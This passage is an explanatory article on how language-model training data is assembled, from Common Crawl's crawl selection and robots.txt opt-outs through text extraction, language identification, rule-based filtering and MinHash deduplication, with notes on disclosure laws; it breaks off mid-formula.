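# How AI training datasets are built: web crawls, filtering models and human raters

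## What a training dataset is and how it comes about

A training dataset is the collection of text, images or other material that a generative AI model learns from. Datasets for the language models behind chatbots consist mostly of web pages, along with academic papers, books and computer code. Datasets for image generators consist of pictures with captions. Developers start with billions of crawled pages, discard most of them, and repeat or rewrite part of what remains. Other models do most of the sorting, because no team of people could read that much.

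Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "House" is usually one token, while a rare surname may break into four or five. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, looks up the actual next token, and measures the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Image generators learn similarly, most commonly by restoring pictures from noisy versions, with the caption as a guide.

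A model trained on a dataset learns to predict text like the text in it. If "colour" appears far more often than "color", the model will tend to write British English. The selection of pages matters so much because only pages in the dataset influence the model, and a page that appears seven times can change the parameters seven times.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers fix this in the later stages of training, called post-training, using example answers, ratings and rewards.

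### Scores, thresholds and embeddings

Most of the selecting rests on one simple device. A classifier is a model that sorts items into kinds, and a quality classifier is a small one that gives each document a score. Developers teach it with two piles of text: a reference set, which it learns to treat as good, and a pile of ordinary web text for contrast. They then choose a threshold and drop every page that scores below it. Suppose a crawler brings in five pages (the pages and scores are imaginary):

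| Page | Score | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook-style explanation of vaccines | 0.93 | kept | kept |
| Forum answer on why bread fails to rise | 0.81 | kept | kept |
| Local newspaper's football report | 0.44 | kept | dropped |
| Diary entry by a retired fisherman | 0.27 | kept | dropped |
| List of discount codes for shoes | 0.03 | dropped | dropped |

A cutoff of 0.2 removes an advertisement from the dataset. A cutoff of 0.5 also removes the match report and the diary, leaving a model to train on plenty of explanation but not much about ordinary life. The score measures only resemblance to the reference set, so a wrong answer about bread, written in the same patient tone as the right one, would probably score about as well.

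Developers often set the threshold by rank. OLMo 2's developers kept only the top 10 percent of web pages by classifier score for this open language model, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on how to tell whether a model trained on a given text. A similar cutoff would keep at most one of the five pages above.

Many scoring models work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, with similar items getting similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a simplified example with two, the bread answer might be (0.7, 0.6), a cake recipe (0.7, 0.5) and the discount list (0.2, −0.5). A simple scoring model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the bread answer gets 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81, the cake recipe 0.78 and the discount list 0.03. The recipe scores well because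 its embedding is close to the bread answer's, even if nobody ever rated a recipe. A model trained on a modest number of examples can therefore be used to filter billions of pages.

### From the crawl to the finished model

Developers usually crawl the web, extract the text, filter it with rules, remove duplicates, score the remainder with models, rewrite some of it, decide how much of each kind of data to include, and then post-train the model on human and AI ratings. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its data along with its models, gives counts for nearly every step in *Olmo 3* (2025).

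The team began with 104 archives from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls the web and publishes the pages. The archives held 252.6 billion documents crawled up to the end of 2024. A program extracted the running text from the HTML. The team then used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, and other rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. It also removed text that wasn't in English. About 38.8 billion documents remained, roughly 15 percent of the original number.

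Removing duplicates caused the next large reduction, since crawlers revisit pages and websites copy one another. Deleting exact copies brought the collection down to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies brought it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recur across pages, such as menus and footers, and left 9.7 billion documents with 36.5 trillion bytes of text. That is about 8.1 trillion tokens, with an average of roughly four and a half letters per token and 840 tokens per document.

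Two small classifiers then labeled every document, one with one of 24 topics and the other with a quality score. The team divided each topic into 20 tiers by score, which made 480 bins to draw from.

The mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each kind of document. To choose it, the researchers trained many tiny models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best. In the chosen mixture, web pages make up 76 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs 14 percent, code 7 percent and Wikipedia 0.04 percent. These shares differ considerably from those in the pool of available documents. The pool held 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and the mixture contains 152 billion, so the model was trained on that material more than four times on average. The mixture contains little more than half as many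 tokens of general web text as the pool held.

Quality scores were used again at this stage, this time to set how often each document appeared in the mixture. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of documents were removed and the top 5 percent appeared seven times each. The final mixture has 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original crawl, though a large share of those removed were duplicates or pages in other languages.

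The team uses rewritten text mostly in midtraining, its name for a shorter stage after the main training run. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion in the main run. More than half of the midtraining tokens are synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote or rewrote. One portion consists of mathematical web pages that were reworded by Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

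The order of the steps can vary. *The Language Modeling Pipeline*, the outline of another open project, Marin, places filtering by quality classifier before removing duplicates.

Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days needed to train the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. The team trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards, many of them for answers that a program can check. Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that post-training consumes tasks, whereas pretraining consumes documents. For a model to practise on a task, developers have to preserve an environment to act in, an intent, a set of tools and a grader. Few such tasks exist ready-made. Hall gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark (a fixed test used to score and compare models). Its makers collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from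 12 software projects and got 2,294 usable tasks.

Human judgment enters this largely automatic process in three places:

- **Reference sets.** Developers pick the texts that a quality classifier learns to treat as good.
- **Ratings that train a scoring model.** Raters score a sample of texts or images, and a model learns to imitate their scores and applies them to the rest.
- **Preference data.** After pretraining, raters, or a model in their place, record which of two or more outputs they like better. Developers can train on these records directly or use them to build a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer.

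In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that project managers and clients often decide which values raters should apply. The researchers also count the people who wrote the web pages as data workers, though many of these writers do not know they contributed.

### How much the data matters

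The effect of this sorting is hard to isolate because developers usually change the data and the model together. In September 2026 two researchers tested them separately. They took a model recipe (the network design and training settings) and an open text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse. The oldest pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb, a far larger and much more carefully filtered crawl.

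They expressed the results as gains in compute efficiency. If a model needs twelve units of computation to reach a score on the old data but only one on the new data, the gain is twelvefold. At a budget of 10^19 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training), data improvements brought a 12.0-fold gain and model improvements a 3.7-fold gain. The two hardly depended on each other. Across all combinations of data and model, tested at about a third of that budget, adding a data effect and a model effect accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

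The experiment was small. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took around 10^24 FLOPs, a hundred thousand times as much as the experiment. The researchers suspect that clean data helps small models most. A large model has spare capacity for mediocre text, and very strict filtering leaves so little text that the model must train on it dozens of times, which does harm. Many improvements to the model also help only at large scale, or exist to keep big training runs from breaking down, so an experiment of this size understates their value.

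The test was also easy and narrow, consisting of ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a deliberately varied corpus with patents, legal opinions and medical papers, scored well below those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably more because of the questions than because of the Pile. "Better data" in this comparison means data that raises scores on such questions.

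For small models on easy questions, six years of better training data helped more than six years of better model design. This fits the suggestion in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, that better data may account for most of what researchers have counted as software progress. Epoch AI adds that other assumptions could change some estimates of that progress by close to a factor of ten, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 should not be applied to the largest models.

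### What the laboratories disclose

Nobody outside the leading laboratories can run such a comparison on their data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of openness in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Five of the points concern the properties of the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, outside access to it, and instructions for replicating it. The companies averaged 15 percent on these five, the lowest figure for any area in the index. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none of the five. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to withhold this information, but IBM met all five, so withholding it is at least partly a choice.

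The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the size of the text data with a ticked box, "More than 10 trillion tokens". It names Common Crawl as a source and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but doesn't explain what counts as quality. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has the same box ticked, lists preference data among the ingredients and covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence.

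AIAL, a research group that collects and grades these summaries, had found 80 by early December 2026 and listed 46 models without one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A and an A+. When enforcement began, the summaries lacked basic details. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which version (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

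Detailed knowledge of how datasets are built therefore comes from open projects like Olmo 3, whose builders publish the documents, the code and the failed attempts. The closed laboratories clearly use similar materials and methods, since their own summaries list crawled pages, synthetic text and filtering. But the biggest companies, according to Hall, seem to have switched to their own crawlers, while open models still get most of their pretraining data from public archives. The published summaries also don't include any laboratory's reference sets or thresholds.

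## Crawling the web and choosing sources

Most open training datasets, including Olmo 3's, start from Common Crawl's archive, and filtering can't recover pages that its crawler never fetched. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded Common Crawl as a nonprofit in 2007 to give researchers and small companies web data that only large search companies had. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the Elbaz family's foundation is still its main funder, and Common Crawl has a staff of about 18.

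For years Common Crawl's users were mainly researchers. That changed after 2020, when OpenAI reported that filtered Common Crawl pages made up more than 80 percent of the tokens gathered for GPT-3. In a Mozilla Foundation report, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Image datasets such as LAION's also start from it. Common Crawl leaves most of the curating to its users. For instance, it keeps hate speech because someone may want to study it.

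### How the crawler chooses pages

A crawler downloads a page, collects the links on it and follows them to further pages. Left alone, it soon ends up on spam pages, because a network of parked domains can generate new pages endlessly. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a trapped crawler can fill 80 percent of a crawl with junk pages trying to sell products.

The engineers therefore rank domains before they choose pages. They treat the web as a network of domains joined by hyperlinks and compute each domain's harmonic centrality:

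*H(x)* = Σ 1 / *d(y, x)*

Here *d(y, x)* is the smallest number of links that lead from domain *y* to domain *x*, and the sum runs over all other domains. A domain one link away adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing. If 40 domains are one link away from a town library, 300 are two links away and 3,000 are three links away, the library scores 40 + 150 + 1,000 = 1,190. An angling club with 2, 40 and 600 domains at those distances scores 222. Google's PageRank gives extra weight to links from important domains. Common Crawl computes both measures but based its selection on harmonic centrality, which its engineers consider better at keeping out spam.

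Baack describes the selection as it worked in 2023:

1. A database called CrawlDB holds the known addresses, about 25 billion at the time, with a score for each and the date and outcome of the last visit. New addresses come from earlier crawls, from small crawls that only look for links, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish.
2. Each address takes its domain's score, then gains or loses points depending on when the crawler last fetched it. New and long-neglected pages get a better chance this way.
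3. A domain with a higher centrality may supply more pages.
4. The score needed to get in moves up or down until the selection reaches the planned number of pages.

The planned number of pages partly reflects a judgment about quality. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and leave users with more junk to filter out. So the first quality filter applies before anyone downloads a page, and it measures only how well other sites link to a domain. A personal diary that nobody links to may never reach a quality classifier.

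Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, but compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that its crawler, CCBot, obeys the file. The lines "User-agent: CCBot" and "Disallow: /" keep it out of a whole site. By default, CCBot also waits a few seconds between requests. It slows down when a server returns errors and waits longer between requests if the site owner asks. Other crawlers sometimes pose as CCBot, so Common Crawl's page *CCBot* explains how to check a visitor's network address.

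### What one crawl contains

Common Crawl's latest archive covers 6 to 19 November 2026 and has 2.20 billion pages, or 382.14 TiB of uncompressed content (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes), according to its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The pages come from 41.2 million hosts under 34.2 million registered domains (shop.example.org and news.example.org would be two hosts under one domain). About 35 percent of the page addresses, or 767.9 million, were new to Common Crawl. In 2023, roughly half of each crawl was new, according to Baack.

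Common Crawl publishes the material in three main formats:

| Format | What the files hold | Compressed size, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | The server's full response, including the page's HTML code | 87.78 TiB |
| WAT | Metadata, such as headers and the links on each page | 14.26 TiB |
| WET | Plain text taken from the HTML | 6.03 TiB |

The WET files contain ready-made text and are 7 percent of the size of the WARC files. Many language model developers still extract their own text from the WARC files, because the WET text includes menus and other clutter.

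The average domain contributes 64 pages, but the number varies widely. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published a tally of the April 2026 crawl in which blog hosts topped the list of domains, partly because the tally counts all the blogs on a service such as Blogger as one domain. About 90 percent of the items were HTML pages. The crawl also included tens of millions of PDFs, many of them cut off because CCBot stops downloading after 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025). Web pages usually fit within this limit, but scanned reports often exceed it, and a PDF reader may not be able to open a file that is missing its end.

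### Why the archive is a sample

Nobody knows how large the web is. Some sites can keep generating new pages on request, such as calendar pages for dates centuries ahead. The director called the web "practically infinite". Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive covers a very small part of the addresses that exist. The archive also lacks complete copies of large sites, including Wikipedia.

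A single crawl reaches a minority of the domains Common Crawl knows about. The link network it built from its June, July and August 2026 crawls has 119.7 million domains, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*, while the November crawl collected pages from 34.2 million. CCBot returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, as Common Crawl (2026) explained in July, so a page missing from the November files may be in an older archive.

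One way to estimate coverage is to compare successive crawls. Suppose a crawler draws a random share *c* of a pool of pages each time, and a share *α* of the pool survives from one year to the next. Two crawls taken *t* years apart should then have this fraction of their pages in common:

*overlap* = *c* × *α*ᵗ

At *t* = 0 the overlap equals *c*. No one runs two independent crawls at the same moment, but a researcher can measure the overlap at longer gaps and extrapolate back to *t* = 0. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) does this with 15 crawls of German university websites. It estimates that 73 percent of the pages survived each year and that one crawl caught 46 percent of the pages it could have reached. At those rates, two crawls a year apart would share about 34 percent of their pages.

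The formula breaks down for Common Crawl itself. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, applied it to the domains in 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. Overlaps between crawls pointed to a stable pool, while the steady arrival of new domains pointed to a fast-changing one. They could reconcile the two only by splitting the pool into a core that appears in every crawl and a shell that comes and goes. With *κ* for the core's share of the pool, the formula becomes

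*overlap* = *κ* + (1 − *κ*) × *c* × *α*ᵗ

where *c* and *α* now describe the shell alone. However far apart two crawls are, their overlap doesn't fall below *κ*. Both measurements put *κ* at about 0.4, so around 40 percent of the domains that Common Crawl considers are permanent fixtures.

The core's share of any one crawl is larger than 40 percent because each crawl misses part of the shell. If a crawl took three-quarters of the shell, the core would supply 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.45), or 47 percent, of its domains. A developer who merges a hundred archives gets the core domains in nearly all of them and some shell domains only once or twice. The division into core and shell is a simplification, since the two measurements still disagree about how much of the shell each crawl catches. Paris and colleagues take this as a sign that the shell is uneven. They found a core of only 6 percent for the German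 university pages, but that figure counts pages, while the 40 percent figure counts domains.

### Languages and regions

Common Crawl runs a language detector on its HTML pages and records the main language of each. English made up a little over 40 percent of pages in the 2025 crawls, far ahead of Russian, German and Japanese. In the August 2026 crawl, 122 language codes each had less than 0.1 percent of the pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically compiled report on the official statistics. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, had 0.0127 percent, or one page in 8,000, and Amharic had one in 22,000.

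The endings of web addresses roughly indicate where pages come from. In the crawls of early 2026, Common Crawl counted 29.7 percent of pages under European endings such as .de and .fr, 8.9 percent under Asian ones and 0.6 percent under African ones. Another 45 percent were under .com or .net, down from 80 percent in 2009. Pages with those two endings can come from anywhere, so the African share is certainly an undercount.

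English is overrepresented on the web itself, and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, adds to the imbalance. The crawler's servers are in the United States, so a site with several language versions may send them the English one. Ranking by links also favours communities that already have many sites linking to one another. If the only link to a page is on Facebook, which blocks CCBot, the crawler will never find the page. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and since December 2024 it has asked speakers of other languages to submit addresses.

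### How refusals change the sample

Dark Visitors, a company that sells tools for tracking crawlers, reports in *What Is CCBot?* that 22 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked CCBot in their robots.txt files by early 2026. Popular sites tend to have high centrality scores and would otherwise supply many pages. Since the entry score adjusts to meet a target, lower-ranked pages should take some of their places. The crawls have also shrunk, from between three and five billion pages a month in the years Baack studied to 2.20 billion now, though it is unclear whether blocking contributed.

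In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, measured how robots.txt restrictions affected C4, a corpus Google had made from a single Common Crawl archive in 2019. They looked up each site's current robots.txt file and found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5 percent of all C4's tokens and over 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. A dataset that honoured these restrictions would therefore lose a much larger share of its news and reference material than of its neglected web pages.

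Some blocks on crawlers don't appear in robots.txt, so anyone who studies opt-outs by reading those files will miss them. Content delivery networks, companies that serve pages on behalf of many sites, can block crawlers before their requests reach a site. Cloudflare, one of the largest, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. These blocks sometimes stop archive crawlers too, a problem that Common Crawl reported from an internet standards workshop.

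A block also applies only to crawls made after the site owner sets it up. Common Crawl's WARC files go back many years and are "immutable once written". Publishers have therefore sent legal requests, and in 2025 Common Crawl began publishing them all in an opt-out registry. That year *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers about its activities. Common Crawl called the accusation false and misleading.

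In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade association of American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. It demanded that Common Crawl stop the scraping and remove protected material from its datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). Common Crawl's director had already told Baack that anyone who wants to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". In *Q2 2026 Update*, written a few days before news of the letter, executive director Skrenta (2026) pointed instead to the registry and to work on a technical standard that would let sites state how others may use their content.

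In 2025, researchers at two Swiss universities trained small models with and without pages from sites that had opted out, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. Common Crawl cites this result on its website. Facts of general interest appear on many sites, so losing some of those sites does little harm. But the models trained without the opted-out pages did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few publishers hold much of the literature.

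### Sources beyond Common Crawl

The large laboratories' own crawlers include OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Publishers use a robots.txt file to set rules for each crawler by name. If a publisher blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot, OpenAI can still get the publisher's pages through Common Crawl, which it also uses.

Developers go elsewhere for material that web pages supply poorly. Code comes mainly from public repositories on sites like GitHub. Academic PDFs and books offer long, carefully argued texts, but most books are under copyright. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. Companies also pay for access to material. OpenAI, for example, has agreements with news publishers and Reddit.

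Two collections avoid the copyright problem by using only public-domain or openly licensed material. The Common Pile (2025) has eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens, many of them from digitised books and newspapers. That is enough to train a capable small model, but only about a third of what Olmo 3's main training run used. Such collections can also be slanted, since books old enough to be out of copyright reflect the language and attitudes of their time.

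### What developers must disclose

The European Union's template for training-data summaries has separate headings for public datasets, licensed data, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data. For crawled pages, providers must name their crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken. A publisher could use this list to check whether its site was in the data, but the first summaries omitted the list.

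Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems that were released or substantially changed since 2022 and are offered to Californians. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the developers bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. Developers may give the size of the datasets as a general range and don't have to list domains.

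The California law also covers filtering. A developer has to state whether it cleaned or modified the data and why, though "to improve quality" would probably be enough of a reason.

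## Turning pages into clean text

A crawler saves a web page as HTML, which mixes the text with formatting codes, scripts and links. Before any quality classifier scores the page, programs extract the text, identify its language, apply simple rules, look for copies elsewhere and check for benchmark questions. Any of these steps can remove the page or part of it.

A forum thread titled "Why won't my bread rise?" might have a menu of 40 links, a question, a long answer, a table of water temperatures and rising times, two short replies ("Thanks, that worked!" and "lol same") and a cookie notice.

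### Extracting the text

An extractor is a program designed to keep a page's main text and remove the boilerplate, such as the menus, notices and footers around it. A widely used one, jusText, splits the page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of linked text and how many very common words it has, such as "the" and "of". A long answer passes easily and a menu fails, but a table of temperatures or a short comment like "lol same" would probably fail too. Trafilatura has more elaborate rules, designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well. Resiliparse uses simpler rules and runs very quickly, but it lets more boilerplate through.

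*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these extraction tools on 10,000 Arabic pages. Trafilatura took 853 seconds and returned an average of 427 words per page, while resiliparse took 25 seconds and returned 1,058. Small models averaged 34.0 percent on Arabic benchmarks when trained on trafilatura's text, 33.6 percent on resiliparse's, and 33.4 percent on Common Crawl's ready-made WET text. The gap between trafilatura and WET text was clearer in English, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus.

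Extractors with similar scores can still differ widely in which pages survive filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same crawl through all three extractors and then through identical filters. Of the pages that survived, 61 percent did so with only one extractor. The filters run only on the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing paragraph can change whether a page passes. Keeping every page that survived with any of the three extractors yielded up to 71 percent more tokens (58 percent after another round of duplicate removal), with no loss on standard benchmarks.

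The choice of extractor matters most for tables. Li and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which one-fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model scored 11.9 with resiliparse, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. A model trained without those pages scored 1.1, so jusText had removed nearly everything useful. Resiliparse separates the cells with spaces, while trafilatura tries to rebuild the table but sometimes loses the cells' contents. Trafilatura also tends to strip line breaks and indentation from computer code, and jusText often drops the code.

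### Identifying the language

A language identifier is a small classifier that usually works from short runs of letters. It returns the most likely language and a confidence between 0 and 1, and developers drop pages below a cut-off. For English, the cut-off was a demanding 0.99 for C4 and 0.65 for FineWeb. Their developers used different identifiers, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

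The bread thread would probably pass both cut-offs. If someone added a grandmother's recipe in Polish and the confidence fell to 0.9, C4 would remove the whole thread, including the English answer, while FineWeb would keep all of it. Short texts are hard to identify because they contain few letter runs, and slang and dialect are hard because their letter runs are unusual. Language identifiers are less accurate on social media posts and nonstandard varieties even in English, so a strict cut-off favours standard English.

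Tests on clean text overstate how well language identifiers work on web text. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues had more than 80 volunteers label lines of web text in 109 languages. They excluded lines under ten characters as too short to identify. GlotLID, an identifier with very wide coverage, had an F1 score of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it supports. F1 combines the share of a language's lines that the identifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. CLD2 scored highest of the eight identifiers on web text, at 79.3, but covers fewer languages. Some lines have no single right answer. Of 2,043 lines that volunteers had given two different labels, 1,218 were labeled as two kinds of Arabic.

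Errors add up quickly for small languages. Suppose one page in 10,000 is in a certain language, and the identifier mistakes one in 1,000 of the other pages for it. A million pages then yield at most 100 real finds and about 1,000 false ones. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a follow-up covering more than 1,000 languages, found that false finds sometimes exceeded 90 percent where a small language has a large close relative. Their remedy for the worst-affected languages was to require words that are common in the language and rare elsewhere. They also gave each language its own cut-off:

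*cut-off* = max(0.3, min(0.9, *median* − *σ*))

Here *median* is the middle confidence among pages labeled with that language, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the confidences vary. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 gets a cut-off of 0.85. With a median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the difference is only 0.20, so the cut-off is set to the minimum of 0.30. In tests on Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 worked best, although it removed almost 65 percent of the pages.

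### Rules written by hand

Two sets of filtering rules still shape most open datasets. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes the rules Google used for C4, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes the ones DeepMind used for its Gopher model.

| Rule set | What the program checks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | End of each line | Lines ending in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark |
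| C4 | Length of each line | Lines of at least 3 words |
| C4 | Length of the page | Pages of at least 5 sentences |
| C4 | Signs of code or filler | Pages without a curly bracket or "lorem ipsum"; lines without "Javascript" |
| Gopher | Length of the page | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Gopher | Average word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Gopher | Hash signs, and ellipses | At most 1 of either per 10 words |
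| Gopher | Line shapes | At most 90 percent of lines starting with a bullet, and 30 percent ending in an ellipsis |
| Gopher | Words containing a letter | At least 80 percent |
| Gopher | Common words | At least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Gopher | Repeated lines | At most 30 percent of lines, and 20 percent of characters |
| Gopher | Repeated phrases | At most 20 percent of characters in the most frequent two-word phrase, falling to 10 percent in repeated ten-word phrases |

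C4's line rules would keep only the bread thread's title, question and answer, along with "Thanks, that worked!", which passes because it ends in an exclamation mark and has three words. They would remove the table and "lol same". Gopher's rules apply to the whole page, so they would probably keep all the text that the extractor had left.

Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules on a 2019 crawl for FineWeb. The punctuation rule raised scores more than any other single rule on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing a plausible continuation, but it removed about 30 percent of all tokens, so they looked for rules that removed less. They computed over 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of one crawl. Wherever the worse version had clearly more pages in some range of a statistic, they tried a cut-off there, which produced 16 candidate rules. They then trained models to test these rules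 and kept three. FineWeb drops a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent.

Filtering rules made for ordinary prose can reject useful pages of other kinds. A page of equations, for example, easily fails Gopher's requirement that 80 percent of words contain a letter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a traditional rule set to 39.1 billion documents for *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and kept 12.7 billion. When they removed five rules and loosened three others, they kept 34.2 billion. The new rules required only 25 words per page and lowered the required share of words containing a letter from 80 to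 26 percent. Pages on mathematics, science and code were exempt from all the rules. These changes also let in more junk, which the team left for a scoring model to filter later.

Other developers have made smaller repairs. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes correcting pages line by line, since even good pages contained leftovers such as "3 likes". In *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, the researchers delete lines without end punctuation but no longer drop pages with many of them, because that rule removed too many valid texts. The rules also need adapting to each language. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) uses a list of common Portuguese words, and Penedo and colleagues reset the limits for FineWeb2 using statistics from each language, since Chinese words have far fewer characters than German ones.

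The evidence that these rules improve models is mixed outside English. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained a separate small Arabic model on the text from each stage of filtering. Average accuracy was 33.6 percent with no filtering, 34.0 with some of the rules, 33.7 with all of them and 34.0 after removing duplicates, but differences this small could be due to chance.

### The word blocklist

C4's best-known rule drops any page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", whatever the context. The list's makers wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where losing a suggestion does little harm. In C4, a listed word in the last reply of the bread thread would remove the whole page, including the answer.

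Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist. The dataset grew from 365 million to 395 million pages and from 156 billion to 198 billion tokens, so the blocklist had removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

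The researchers also clustered 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. About 31 percent of the pages were in clusters of mostly sexual content, and other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics. Because word lists also affect some social groups much more than others, Gopher's developers used Google's SafeSearch filter instead.

### Finding near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. A program turns each page's text into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same text, and keeps one page per number. But if another site reposts a page with a new date, the number changes completely. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, since a billion pages make 5 × 10^17 pairs. Most developers instead find near-copies with a shortcut called MinHash, which works in three steps.

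1. **Shingles.** The program breaks each page into overlapping runs of words, called shingles or n-grams. With five-word shingles, "the dough did not rise because the yeast was old" gives six. The similarity *s* of two pages, known as Jaccard similarity, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together. If "dead" replaces "old", five of seven shingles match and *s* is 0.71. If "grow" replaces "rise" in the middle, only one of eleven matches and *s* is 0.09.
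2. **Signatures.** A hash function gives every shingle a number that is as good as random, and the program records the smallest number on each page. Any shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two pages record the same one only if they share that shingle. The chance of this is exactly *s*. Repeating the process with many hash functions gives each page a short list of numbers, its signature.
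3. **Bands.** The program cuts the signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers each and treats two pages as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one band agree.

A given band agrees with probability *s*^*r*. All *b* bands fail to agree with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, so the chance of a match is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

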